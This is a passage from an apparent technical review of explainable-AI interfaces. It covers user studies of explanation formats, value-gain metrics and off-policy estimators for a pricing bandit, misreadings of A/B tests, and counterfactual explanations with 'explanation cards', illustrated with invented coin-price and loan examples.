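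People with interactive pages got about two more questions right than people with static ones, and took nearly five minutes longer. The white-box chart added about one more correct answer. Participants with both averaged about 7.5 out of 12, a substantial gain over the control group's 4.6, but even with this best interface they got more than a third of the questions wrong. Some of the benefit of interactive pages may have come from the extra time rather than the controls, since people could explore for as long as they liked.

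In this experiment, the white-box chart improved people's scores on objective comprehension but not their sense of having understood the algorithm. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart made people aware of how complicated the algorithm was. None of the interfaces changed how much people trusted the algorithm, and some participants said they disliked the idea of a machine making such decisions.

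The participants were not admissions staff, and a busy practitioner may not have five minutes for every case. The time is easier to justify for someone who oversees a system and checks it once a month. The control also has to match the decision. The manager of the coin prices would learn little from changing one player's country to see which price comes up. A switch that removed the $0.99 offer and showed the estimated loss would be more useful, though Cheng and colleagues' experiment gives no direct evidence about such a control.

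### Charts, text or both

When Haas and colleagues asked people at BMW to choose among four designs, significantly more picked a text explanation than chance would predict. The preference was strongest among the assessors who handle the requests, and some of the legal experts also asked for text. Readers need no training in charts to understand a text explanation, and a practitioner can repeat it to a customer or patient.

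However, BMW's text ranked the factors without showing how large each one was. "Mileage mattered more than age" could describe a gap of €10 or €1,000. When a decision depends on size, the interface has to include the number, either in the sentence or on a chart beside it.

Large language models can now write such text for each case, and experiments consistently find that people like it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts from five explanation methods, with and without text that a model generated from the chart and its context. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26, both on five-point scales. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) compares a SHAP chart alone, the chart with generic text, and the chart with text written for the context. Laypeople found the contextual version clearest, but for experts it was hardly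 better than the generic one.

These ratings all measure subjective understanding, so they can't distinguish readers who understood the chart from readers who were only reassured by fluent text. If text raises trust without raising comprehension, it could make overreliance worse.

Some evidence suggests that text can also improve comprehension. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Martens and colleagues in which people saw either SHAP output or a story that a language model had written from it. Those who saw the story tended to have a much better objective understanding of the model's reasoning. General users also found stories more convincing than SHAP output alone in 93% of cases. Because the stories replaced the SHAP output, the result reflects the difficulty of reading that output as much as the quality of the stories.

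A chat assistant should in theory do better still, since readers can ask about whatever confuses them. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) tested one on 42 professionals whose jobs involve making decisions. The participants predicted bicycle rentals with help from a deliberately flawed model, which, for example, predicted more rentals in high winds. Everyone saw the model's predictions and contribution charts. Half could also question an assistant built on a language model, and the other half a fixed list of questions and answers. The researchers then removed both kinds of help, and the participants made new predictions and took a test on what they had learned.

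The group with the chat assistant and the group with a page of written answers did equally well. Participants correctly answered about 48% of the questions on how the model behaved and 33% of those on where it went wrong, compared with 20% and 17% for guessing. Their predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, while the model's were off by 121. They had learned something useful, but many made little use of either form of help, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference between the groups. The experiment had no group without help, so it can't show whether the written answers contributed anything.

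Kruschel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chat assistants did improve objective understanding compared with static pages, and evidence that they can encourage overreliance. The results may differ because of what the assistants were compared with. A chat assistant that beats a bare dashboard may only be making up for missing instructions, which a team could write once and check by hand. Generated text needs checking every time, because it may misstate the numbers it describes. One system, Explingo, uses a second language model to grade each explanation on criteria including accuracy and completeness. For the coin-price page, whose three questions hardly change from month to month, fixed sentences filled in with current figures would probably work as well and carry less risk.

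### Uncertainty, sample sizes and labels

Metica's interviewees asked about uncertainty, and six of the fourteen intensive care clinicians wanted to see how certain a prediction was or whether it might be biased. One doctor asked for "shades of confidence" rather than just a score.

An estimate alone doesn't show how much data it is based on. Suppose the page shows that removing the $0.99 offer would cost 17 cents per player. With data on 1,000 players, the margin of error might be 30 cents either way, and the offer could well be losing money. With 100,000 similar players, the margin would shrink to about 3 cents, because a hundred times as much data makes it roughly ten times narrower. The page should give both the margin and the number of players. The number can also help readers spot a problem that the margin may not reveal. Hohman and colleagues describe a model that has learned mostly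 from older homes worth $100,000 to $300,000 and then values a new one at $400,000. A reader who sees that the data included almost no new homes has good reason to doubt the prediction.

None of these studies compared the same page with and without margins of error. The case for showing them rests on what practitioners ask for and on the mistakes they can make when a number appears without one. Readers can also misread a margin, as they could the range in Metica's "dollars spent" column, so the page needs a written explanation of what the margin measures.

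Labels are easy to change, but a designer can misjudge which ones need changing. Bhattacharya and colleagues' mock-up had a panel called "Risk Recovery", a chart of how the patient's risk had changed over the months. Almost half of the eleven interviewees found it hard to interpret, and one asked for more text. The team kept the title, added the hover descriptions and made the risk zones light up under the mouse. In the second study, healthcare workers still rated it the hardest of the five panels to understand, even though 91% gave correct answers on the task for which they mainly used it. The title may be part of the problem, since the chart can also show a rising risk, and "Risk over time" would be plainer.

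The label for a counterfactual metric has to show both what is measured and what it is compared with. "Uplift" on the manager's page could mean a gain over the old price, over the best single price or over last month. "Extra spending per player, compared with charging everyone $2.99" is longer, but it gives the unit and the alternative, and it makes clear that zero would mean the bandit was earning no more than the fixed price.

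## Measuring what each part of the system is worth

A label can name the alternative only once the builder has chosen one, and for a counterfactual metric that choice is part of the calculation. Maher and colleagues define value gain, g, as the difference between the values of two policies:

g = V(π) − V(π′)

V is a policy's value, here the average spending per player. The company runs policy π, and π′ is the same policy without some part. If π′ keeps only the baseline arm, g is the whole system's uplift in dollars. If π′ lacks one offer, g is that offer's value gain, and if π′ can't use a context field, g is that field's value gain.

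### Four prices and three groups of players

Suppose the game company used to charge everyone $0.99 for its coins and now lets a bandit choose among four prices. Players fall into three groups of equal size. Group A plays on phones and has never bought anything, group B plays on phones and has bought before, and group C plays on tablets and has bought before. The table gives invented figures for each group's spending per player at each price.

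| Group | $0.99 (baseline) | $2.99 | $3.99 | $9.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 1.20 |
| Average if everyone saw this price | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The best policy offers $0.99 to A, $2.99 to B and $9.99 to C, and earns 80 cents per player. Offering everyone the baseline price earns 40 cents, so the uplift is 40 cents per player.

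Now remove one offer at a time and let the bandit give each group the best of what remains:

| Offer removed | What changes | Value without it | Value gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.99 | A gets $2.99 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| $2.99 | B gets $3.99 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| $3.99 | Nothing | 0.80 | 0 |
| $9.99 | C gets $2.99 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The baseline has a value gain of 5 cents because it is compared with a bandit that can't offer $0.99. That bandit would have to show group A $2.99, and the group would spend 45 cents instead of 60. Metica's three interviewees could not identify this comparison.

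The $2.99 and $3.99 offers look nearly worthless because each can replace the other. A manager who expected to lose a cent per player by removing both would lose 10 cents, since group B would then spend only 30 cents at either remaining price.

For the same reason, the sum of the column, 26 cents, is not the uplift or any other useful quantity. An offer's worth depends on what else is available. Adding $3.99 to the baseline alone would bring in 18 cents per player, but adding it to the other three brings in nothing. Shapley averaging, which averages each part's contribution over every order of adding the parts, is another way to share the credit. After removing any offer, the team has to recalculate the rest of the column.

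### What the altered policy does instead

These figures depend on what the bandit does when an offer is missing, which Maher and colleagues' definition leaves to the builder. If group C gets $2.99 instead of $9.99, the removal costs 20 cents per player. If C goes back to the original $0.99, it costs 30 cents. A programmer might instead keep the bandit's old probabilities for the remaining offers and scale them up so they add to 100%. With an ε-greedy bandit, group C would then see the other three prices at random, and the loss would be 24 cents.

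Measuring the value of a context field involves a similar choice, between retraining the bandit without the field and only blanking the field out. A bandit retrained without the device field can't tell group B from group C. Its best single price for the two groups is $9.99, so B spends 30 cents less and the field is worth 10 cents per player. If the builder only blanks out the field, and the existing bandit treats a blank as a phone, group C gets $2.99 and the field appears to be worth 20 cents per player. Retraining is the right comparison for a manager thinking of dropping the field, while blanking it out shows what would happen if the data feed failed.

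The bars for context fields don't add up either. Retraining without purchase history costs 5 cents, because A and B both get $2.99. Removing both fields costs 25 cents, not the 15 cents the separate bars add up to, because the bandit then has to charge everyone the same price and can earn at most 55 cents. The bars can also add up to too much. If only the combination of two fields reveals the best price, removing either one loses the entire benefit, so the two bars add up to twice that benefit.

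The company gains the 25 cents from personalising prices at all. It gained the other 15 cents of the uplift because $0.99 was a poor fixed price, and it could keep those by setting a better fixed price, without a bandit.

The altered policy also has to explore as much as the real one. Suppose the bandit picks prices at random for 8% of its traffic, so each group sees its best price 94% of the time and each of the others 2%. The bandit then earns about 78 cents instead of 80. If the builder compares it with an altered policy that never explores, $3.99 gets a value gain of about minus 2 cents, even though that loss is the cost of exploring.

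### Estimating results that nobody recorded

In practice the company doesn't know the figures in the first table, so it has to use off-policy evaluation on its logs to estimate what the altered policy would have earned. Suppose the logs cover 10,000 players, about 3,333 in each group, with the 8% exploration just described. The team wants to know the value gain of $9.99 and compares the two policies with exploration switched off in both, to keep the arithmetic short.

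**Inverse propensity weighting** uses data from players who happened to see the offer the altered policy would have shown them. A propensity is the bandit's probability of choosing an offer.

1. Find the players whose offer matches the altered policy's choice. In group C, these are the 2% who saw $2.99, or about 67 people.
2. Give each of them a weight of 1 divided by the propensity. Here that is 1 ÷ 0.02, so each person counts 50 times and the 67 stand for all 3,333. In groups A and B, the weight is only 1 ÷ 0.94, or about 1.06.
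3. Multiply each person's spending by the weight, add up the results and divide by 10,000.

If the altered policy also makes random choices, the weight becomes the ratio of the two policies' probabilities:

V(π′) ≈ average of [π′(a, x) ÷ π(a, x)] × r

x is the player's context, a is the offer they saw and r is what they spent. When the propensities are right, the estimate is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off. About 13 of the 67 people would buy at $2.99. One more buyer would count as 50 buyers and raise the altered policy's estimated value by 1.5 cents per player. Chance could easily add or remove six buyers, so the estimate of 20 cents for $9.99 has a margin of error of about 11 cents either way. For $2.99, the margin is 12 cents and the true gain is 1 cent. The company would need about one and a half million players to narrow that margin to a cent.

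**The direct method** fits a model that predicts spending from the context and the offer. The team uses it to predict what each player would spend under the altered policy, then averages the predictions:

V(π′) ≈ average of r̂(x, π′)

where r̂ is the model's prediction. No one counts 50 times, so the estimate is much steadier, but a poor model can make it steadily wrong. Suppose the team wants to know the value gain of $0.99, without which group A would get $2.99. Nearly all the players who saw $2.99 were in group B. A crude model that looks only at the price would therefore predict almost 60 cents for group A as well, when the true figure is 45. The dashboard would then show $0.99 as worth almost nothing instead of 5 cents.

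The margin of error wouldn't reveal the problem. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) shows that the direct method usually varies much less than weighting but tends to have a much larger bias. On the ZOZOTOWN logs, for example, a model-based method produced a narrow interval that missed the true click rate.

**The doubly robust estimator** starts from the model's prediction and corrects it with the weighted records:

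V(π′) ≈ average of { r̂(x, π′) + [π′(a, x) ÷ π(a, x)] × (r − r̂(x, a)) }

In the example, the model predicts 60 cents for group A at $2.99. The 67 people in group A who saw that price spent 45 cents on average, so the correction subtracts 15 cents.

The doubly robust estimate is right on average if either the model or the propensities are right. Dudík and colleagues prove that if both are wrong, the bias depends on the product of the two errors. Suppose that group C spends 60 cents at $2.99 but the model predicts 70, and that the logged propensity is 2% when the true one is 1.8%. For that group, the direct method is off by 10 cents, weighting by 6 cents, and the doubly robust estimator by 1 cent.

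Dudík and colleagues tested the three methods on nine public classification datasets, where the correct label of every item is known. They treated the labels as arms and revealed the result of only one randomly chosen label per item. Over 500 repetitions, weighting and the doubly robust estimator were right on average, but the direct method was not. The doubly robust estimator also varied less than weighting. The test favored weighting over the direct method because the researchers knew the exact propensities and used a simple linear model.

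The doubly robust estimator would help only slightly with the coin prices. Even with a perfect model of average spending, it would narrow the margin for $9.99 only from about 11 cents to 10, because the correction still depends on 67 people and nobody can predict which of them will buy. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) also warns that a model fitted to a bandit's logs may be unstable when the bandit keeps changing its behaviour. In its simulations, a simple weighted estimator competed well with methods that add such a model, and was sometimes more stable.

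### Newer estimators

Plain weighting also goes wrong when, by chance, too many or too few people see an offer. If 80 people instead of 67 in group C saw $2.99, they would count as 4,000 players in a group of 3,333, and the altered policy would appear to earn 64 cents instead of 60. Self-normalised weighting divides the result by the average weight, which here brings it back to 60 cents. It adds a small bias that shrinks as the logs grow.

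*Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (Spear, Komorowski et al., 2026) makes this correction among similar players instead of across all of them. In most of the paper's tests, its estimator beat self-normalised weighting with estimated propensities and did about equally well with known ones. It did worse when rewards were continuous instead of successes and failures. A studio that records its propensities and measures rewards in dollars therefore has little reason to switch.

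Another improvement is to estimate the difference between two policies directly. Removing $3.99 changes nobody's offer in the example, so each player's record has the same weight in both values and the difference is exactly zero. If the dashboard estimated the two values separately and combined their margins of error as if the estimates were independent, it would show uncertainty about a difference known to be zero. Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, show that the direct comparison gives a narrower interval when the two estimates tend to rise and fall together. In one simulation, repeated 1,000 times, their approach was also more likely to detect real differences. Many methods still produce intervals for only one policy at a time (*Bayesian Inference of Contextual Bandit Policies via Empirical Likelihood*, 2026), so a team should check whether its software calculates an interval for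 the difference.

### Margins of error from a bandit's logs

The usual formula for a margin of error assumes that one player's record doesn't affect another's, but in a bandit, early purchases affect which offers later players see. An offer that does badly at first through bad luck is shown to fewer players, so its average may stay too low.

*Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis, 2026) develops an interval for the gap between the best available policy and a baseline. For each player in order, the method chooses the policy that looks best on earlier records and tests it on that player, whose own data was not used in the choice. It then averages the results, giving noisier ones less weight.

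The method requires the bandit to keep exploring, though the amount can shrink over time. Standard Thompson sampling doesn't qualify because its probabilities can fall too fast, but a company can fix this by setting a minimum probability for each offer. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest comparing the interval with the cost of building and running a personalised policy. If even the top of the interval is below that cost, personalising probably isn't worthwhile. They also reanalysed an experiment on help for job seekers in Jordan. Their estimates were generally more cautious than the original ones but still showed that personalising the help benefited Syrian refugees.

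A team can also exaggerate a gain by choosing a policy and judging it on the same data. The policy that looks best usually does so partly by chance, which inflates its estimated value. To avoid this, Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, use one part of the data to choose the best personalised policy and the best single option, then compare them on another part. They rotate the parts, repeat the process with many random splits and average the results.

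One of their datasets came from a trial of depression treatments with 647 patients. Earlier analyses of the trial had found no benefit from personalising treatment, and they found none with their test either. A simpler method that split the patients in half only once would have shown a significant benefit in 8% of random splits, so an analyst using it could have got the wrong answer by chance.

Their test measures the quantity that was 25 cents in the coin example, but a studio couldn't simply run it on a bandit's logs. The test assumes that earlier results didn't influence who got which option. It also assumes that one option is better than all the others, but in the example $2.99 and $9.99 tie at 55 cents.

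### When the logs can't give an answer

Suppose the bandit had stopped exploring and everyone in group C saw $9.99. No one in that group would match the altered policy, so plain weighting would count the group's spending as zero. The altered policy would appear to earn 40 cents per player instead of 60, and the value gain of the $9.99 price would double from 20 cents to 40, with no sign in the result that it was wrong.

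The logs must have common support, which means that the real policy had some chance of showing an offer to any kind of player the altered policy might show it to (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015, *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*). According to *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026), existing methods can't evaluate new or barely explored options, and their estimates vary more when samples are small.

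*Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (2026) distinguishes options that the bandit never chose in some contexts from options it never chose at all. If tablet players were never offered the $2.99 price, a model could estimate their spending from phone players who were. The logs hold no purchases at a new price of $5.99. The dashboard should show "not enough data" instead of a number in both cases. The same message would suit an offer that only a handful of people in a group have seen.

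The company should also record the propensity each time the bandit makes a choice, because reconstructing it later can introduce errors. Thompson sampling makes this harder because it picks the arm with the highest random draw without calculating the probability of each choice. *Counterfactual Inference under Thompson Sampling* (Jeunen, 2025) derives formulas for these probabilities in several common kinds of model.

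### Checking an estimate on real players

A/B testing is still the "gold standard" for comparing decision systems, according to *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025). Before permanently removing the $9.99 offer, the company could remove it for half of the next 10,000 players. The margin of error would be about 6 cents, compared with 11 cents from the logs. If the offer is worth 20 cents per player, the test would cost about $1,000 in lost spending. That seems a reasonable price if the company would otherwise remove the offer based on data from 67 people.

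The team can make the same test slightly more precise by concentrating on players whom the change affects. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, proves that when two policies would choose the same action, the result adds noise but no information about the difference between them. Groups A and B see the same prices either way, so giving them no weight would narrow the margin from about 6.3 cents to 5.6.

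### How people misread A/B tests

Marketers will probably read a bandit dashboard the way they read A/B tests, and even people who write about A/B tests often misread them. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects mistakes from software vendors and books. A common one is to read "95% confidence" as a 95% chance that an improvement is real. The figure comes from the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the change had no effect.

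Suppose a company tests 1,000 changes and 100 of them are real improvements, a success rate similar to those reported for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix. With standard settings, it will detect about 80 of the real improvements. About 22 of the 900 useless changes will also look like significant wins, so 22% of the announced wins are false. Similarly, if a dashboard has 20 rows and none of the parts has any effect, about one of the 20 will probably fall outside its 95% margin by chance.

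Percentages can make results from small samples look impressive. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test that reported a 337% lift because 12 of 75 visitors responded to the new page and 3 of 82 to the old one. They calculate that detecting a 10% improvement would have taken about 41,600 visitors per version. Metica's interviewees relied on a percentage uplift alone, so they too could have trusted a result from too small a sample.

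Statistical training doesn't always prevent people from misreading test results. *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2017) describes a study, reported by Gigerenzer in 2004, in which people in psychology departments judged six false statements about a simple test result. All 44 students judged at least one of the statements true, as did 24 of the 30 people who taught statistics. The study tested academics on a t-test, so it can't show how often marketers misread a dashboard.

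The evidence from companies is less formal. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) draws on thousands of experiments at Microsoft, where the researchers repeatedly saw teams misinterpret changes in metrics.

Another mistake is to compare groups that were different from the start. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) summarises research by Michael Braun and Eric Schwartz on advertising platforms. Because these platforms target ads, they may show two ads in a test to different kinds of people. Braun and Schwartz object to presenting the results as if they came from balanced experiments, and to the decisions managers make on that basis. A bandit causes the same problem by design. In the coin example, players who saw $9.99 spent $1.16 on average, because most of them were in group C. If everyone saw that price, the average would be 55 cents.

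### Rewriting "expected benefit"

The replacement heading, "Loss per player if you remove this offer", still needs a line underneath: "Average over all players, if the bandit chose the best of the other offers instead. Don't add rows together." The entry for $9.99 could read "20 cents (margin of error: 9 to 31)". The entry for $2.99 should include "too uncertain to tell", because its range runs from a gain of 11 cents to a loss of 13.

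The interface could show the uplift as "40 cents more per player than charging everyone $0.99", with a second line for the 25 cents gained over the best single price.

These labels are guesses until someone tests them with readers. The only direct evidence on how practitioners read a value gain column seems to be Metica's three interviews, so a team should check whether readers make particular mistakes. The questions below use the coin example.

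| Wrong reading | Question to ask | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The column compares each offer with the original price | Would charging everyone $9.99 earn 20 cents more than charging everyone $0.99? | The column can't tell you |
| The entry is what players spend at that price | How much do players who see $9.99 spend? | The column can't tell you |
| The loss applies only to players who saw the offer | What would removing $9.99 cost across 10,000 players? | About $2,000 |
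| The original price should show zero | Why does $0.99 have a value of its own? | Some players spend more at $0.99 than at any other price |
| Zero means that nobody buys | Do players refuse to pay $3.99? | No, another offer does the same job |
| Rows add up | Would removing both $2.99 and $3.99 cost 1 cent? | Not necessarily; the team has to calculate it separately |
| A positive estimate is a proven benefit | Do the data show that $2.99 is worth keeping? | No, the margin of error includes zero |

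The question about removing two offers is especially important because a manager tidying up the price list is likely to remove several low-scoring offers at once.

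## Showing what would have changed a decision

A loan officer has to explain a refusal to a customer who wants to know what would have led to approval. To produce this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, the bank's software searches for an application that closely resembles the customer's but would be approved.

### Searching for the nearest approval

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year, has $4,000 in a current account and applies for a loan. The bank's model rejects the application. To find out what would have changed the result, a program makes altered copies of the application, runs each one through the model and scores it.

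Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, use a simple score in which lower is better:

loss = P + sum over all inputs of [w × size of the change ÷ span]

P is 0 if the result changes and 100 if it doesn't, so any set of inputs that gets approved ranks ahead of any that gets refused. The span is the gap between an input's lowest and highest values, and dividing by it makes years comparable with dollars. The weight, w, sets how heavily a change to that input counts.

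Suppose ages span 60 years, incomes $200,000 and balances $100,000, and every weight is 1. With invented results, some of the candidates might look like this:

| Altered application | Result | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balance of $9,000 | Refused | 100.05 |
| Age of 29 | Approved | 0.05 |
| Balance of $14,000 | Approved | 0.10 |
| Income of $60,000 and balance of $10,000 | Approved | 0.11 |
| Income of $80,000 | Approved | 0.15 |

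Becoming three years younger scores best, so the bank has to set the program to hold age fixed. The $14,000 balance then has the best score.

In practice, a program can't try every combination of values. Kölmel and colleagues' version starts with a set of candidates, changes some values at random, swaps values between candidates, keeps the best candidates and repeats until the scores stop improving. It may miss the nearest set of values that would have been approved.

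The answer also depends on the bank's settings. If the bank doubles the weight on the balance because saving is slow, the last three losses become 0.20, 0.17 and 0.15, and the program suggests a higher income instead. One customer with $1 million in the bank would have the opposite effect, because the span for balances would grow tenfold and changes to the balance would add very little to the loss. The model is the same in each case, so a customer who hears only about the balance shouldn't conclude that income didn't matter.

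Most programs need further limits. To explain predicted house prices, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, fixed each house's postcode, energy efficiency and monument status, required at least one bathroom and allowed no construction year after 2024. Limits on single inputs don't prevent impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job. To exclude those, the program has to check that the altered case resembles real ones. But Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023), in *Let's go to the Alien Zoo*, cite their own 2022 study, in which requiring this kind of plausibility made explanations less usable in some settings.

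In Günther and colleagues' example, the bank explains the result by suggesting that the applicant increase her balance to $14,000 to get the loan when she reapplies. The search supports only a narrower statement: "With a balance of $14,000 instead of $4,000, and everything else the same, the model would have approved this application." The bank could also show this on a screen as a small card with "$4,000" crossed out and "$14,000" beside it.

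### What the applicant takes for granted

The applicant now plans to reach the target at 34 by saving $5,000 a year, which an expected raise to $55,000 would allow. Günther and colleagues point out that a plan like this relies on assumptions the bank never confirmed. She assumes that a larger change, such as saving $16,000, would also work, and that the advice will still apply after other changes, such as a higher income and being two years older. She may also assume that similar people get similar advice, and pass hers on to a friend with similar finances.

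Whether she is right depends on the model's decision boundary, which separates the applications it approves from those it refuses. Imagine a model that approves everyone aged 30 to 40 who earns more than $45,000 and has more than $13,500. Her plan works. Now imagine one that approves people with her income only if they are aged 31 to 33 and have between $13,500 and $15,000. It could produce exactly the same explanation, but everything she assumed would be wrong:

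- If she saves $16,000, she has too much.
- If she takes two years to save $14,000, she is too old.
- If her 32-year-old friend has $3,000 and adds the same $10,000, the friend ends up with $13,000 and gets another refusal.

A model can learn such rules from data, even though nobody would write them by hand. A random forest, for example, combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which is a series of yes-or-no cut-offs. Together, the cut-offs can create small, irregular regions where applicants are approved. Günther and colleagues trained a forest of 20 trees to predict whether people had high incomes. In one case, working more hours changed the prediction to high, but working slightly more than that changed it back. They accept that a bank is unlikely to use such an odd model, but argue that an applicant has no way of knowing whether it does.

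They also prove the stronger result that a counterfactual given without a surrounding region where it holds provides no information, in their mathematical sense, about how a complex model treats other cases. This is because a flexible enough model can give any answer at one point without changing its answers elsewhere. A promise that larger balances also work isn't enough by itself, because it covers only people who match the altered application exactly in every other respect.

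### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose that whoever provides an explanation should work out when it holds and print this on an "explanation card". In their example, which uses German credit data, a bank refuses an applicant who has no savings and suggests saving 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, the advice also holds for any larger amount, provided the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Changes to housing or other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. Applicants younger than 26.5 with similar finances get the same refusal and advice.

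Few applicants would guess that opening a checking account could undo the advice. On another card, for a model that predicts income, the advice is to get a master's degree and work 32 hours a week instead of 25. This holds only if the person's education goes no further than a master's, so a doctorate might undo the result.

For a single decision tree, the provider can read these limits from the tree's cut-offs. In the simple loan model above, the $14,000 advice holds for ages 30 to 40, incomes above $45,000 and balances above $13,500. Subtracting the suggested $10,000 from the balance limit shows that refused applicants in the same age and income range could also use the advice if they have more than $3,500. The applicant's friend, who has $3,000, could not. Finding the limits takes more work for other kinds of model, because they don't follow from one short list of cut-offs.

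The size of the region matters too. In Günther and colleagues' mathematics, even a tiny region counts as informative, but advice that fails after a $50 change is of little use. The card would at least show this limit, but it can't protect the applicant if the bank retrains its model while she is saving. A bank that uses such cards should add an expiry date or promise to honour the advice.

Günther and colleagues leave testing the cards on readers to future work, but they cite a 2024 study by VanNostrand and colleagues in which people found counterfactuals that cover a region easier to understand. The best argument for the cards is that they make the provider responsible for stating what follows from an explanation. The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to give the organisations that use them the information needed to interpret the output. Günther and colleagues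 think the cards could help providers meet this requirement, which applies to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027.

### A card for SHAP values

People can make similar mistakes with SHAP values. In Günther and colleagues' example, a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease, and the SHAP value for a 43-year-old patient's age is −0.22. The doctor may wrongly assume that similar patients have similar values. In one of the models the researchers trained, the patient's nearest neighbours included people of almost the same age, some with positive values and some with negative ones.

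The doctor could instead look at a dependence plot, which has a dot for each patient, with age along the bottom and the SHAP value for age up the side. Dots that rise from left to right can make it seem that the predicted risk rises with age even when it falls, because the plot leaves out the SHAP values of the other inputs, which can also change when age does. Suppose ten more years raise the value for age by 0.1 but lower the value for chest pain during exercise by 0.3. The prediction falls by 0.2 although the dots rise. Günther and colleagues show a real case of this kind. The plot matches the prediction exactly only if the model is additive, meaning that each input adds its own amount regardless of the others.

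The SHAP card lets the doctor check whether the model is close to additive for patients like this one. The software finds the 50 most similar patients, varies the age of each and records how the prediction changes. Two dotted lines on the plot mark the largest and smallest changes. The doctor can read the plot roughly as the effect of age only if the lines are close together.

This card is much harder to read than the one for loans, as Günther and colleagues acknowledge. Readers who already find a dependence plot confusing must also judge the gap between two more lines. "Similar" is also loose, since the group in their full example covers men aged 29 to 62. For most doctors, a plain sentence such as "Do not use this plot to judge the effect of age" would probably be more useful than the dotted lines. Nobody has tested this card on readers either.

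### A range instead of a single value

Giving a range is a simpler way to show that advice has some leeway. Instead of "a balance of $14,000", the bank could write "any balance from $14,000 to $24,000".

Röber and colleagues tested ranges on 236 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Four groups saw a model's predictions of Dutch house prices. One group got no explanation, and the other three got SHAP scores, single-value counterfactuals or ranges. The counterfactuals showed what would have lowered the predicted price by €50,000.

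In the first 20 trials, participants saw the model's prediction and any explanation, then estimated the real price. Estimates from participants shown ranges were significantly closer to the real price than those from participants given no explanation, but only by about a sixth of a standard deviation. The other two groups did not differ significantly from the group without explanations. In the next 20 trials, participants guessed the model's prediction before seeing it, and no group did better than the others.

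In the last 30 trials, participants chose between making their own estimate and leaving it to the model. The group with ranges chose the model more often than the group without explanations. This difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house.

The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, and single values helped about three quarters as much as ranges, so Röber and colleagues go too far in concluding that ranges are superior. The group with ranges trusted the model more but was no better at predicting what it would do. Trusting it was often sensible here, because people generally made larger errors on their own, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would have noticed a bad model.

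### One example or several

Several examples can be more useful than one, because a customer who can't save $10,000 may be able to ask for a smaller loan. Seeing several may also give a better idea of how the model works. Bove (2023) tested this in a doctoral thesis, *Conception et évaluation d'interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique*. The analysis covers 109 volunteers at a Paris laboratory who knew little about AI or finance. All saw the same case, a 26-year-old graphic designer whose loan application had failed.

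One group saw a single counterfactual, a second saw a grid of them, and a third saw the grid with tools for comparing them, including filters and a label showing how feasible each change was. The groups averaged 4.16, 5.14 and 5.0 correct answers out of seven. Seeing several counterfactuals therefore added almost one correct answer, and the comparison tools brought no further gain. On a test of 14 questions, people with and without the tools again scored about the same. But only people with the tools were significantly more satisfied than those who saw a single counterfactual.

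Participants still had the page in front of them when they answered, and some questions required little more than checking whether a listed change would have worked. Bove's results therefore show that several examples help people read the explanation of one refusal, but not that people could predict the next applicant's result.

### Letting readers steer the search

An interface can also let readers decide which inputs the program may change. Kölmel and colleagues tested this in a 2026 laboratory study of 64 students, all from technical or engineering courses. The data had no real-world meaning, and the students had 30 minutes to work out which of five inputs, labelled A to E, affected a yes-or-no result. Each click produced ten counterfactuals. One group had fixed search settings, another had settings that the computer varied at random, and a third controlled the settings with sliders.

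All three groups averaged between 7.4 and 7.7 out of 10, with no significant difference. The students with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but they found the work more demanding and frustrating. They also rated their understanding lower, at 3.1 out of 7 compared with 4.3.

These results seem to conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues, who found that interactive pages improved comprehension. But their static pages showed only a fixed set of applicants, whereas every student in the newer study could generate as many examples as they liked. The earlier benefit may have come from seeing more cases rather than from being in control. Kölmel and colleagues had about 21 students in each group, though, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit from control.

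Sliders may still be useful when the goal is advice. An applicant who can't earn more has a good reason to exclude income from the search. Nobody in the experiment had such a reason, because "input B" meant nothing to them. But a "show me another way" button and a checkbox for "I can't change this" would probably serve a bank's customers better than five sliders.

### Why the studies disagree

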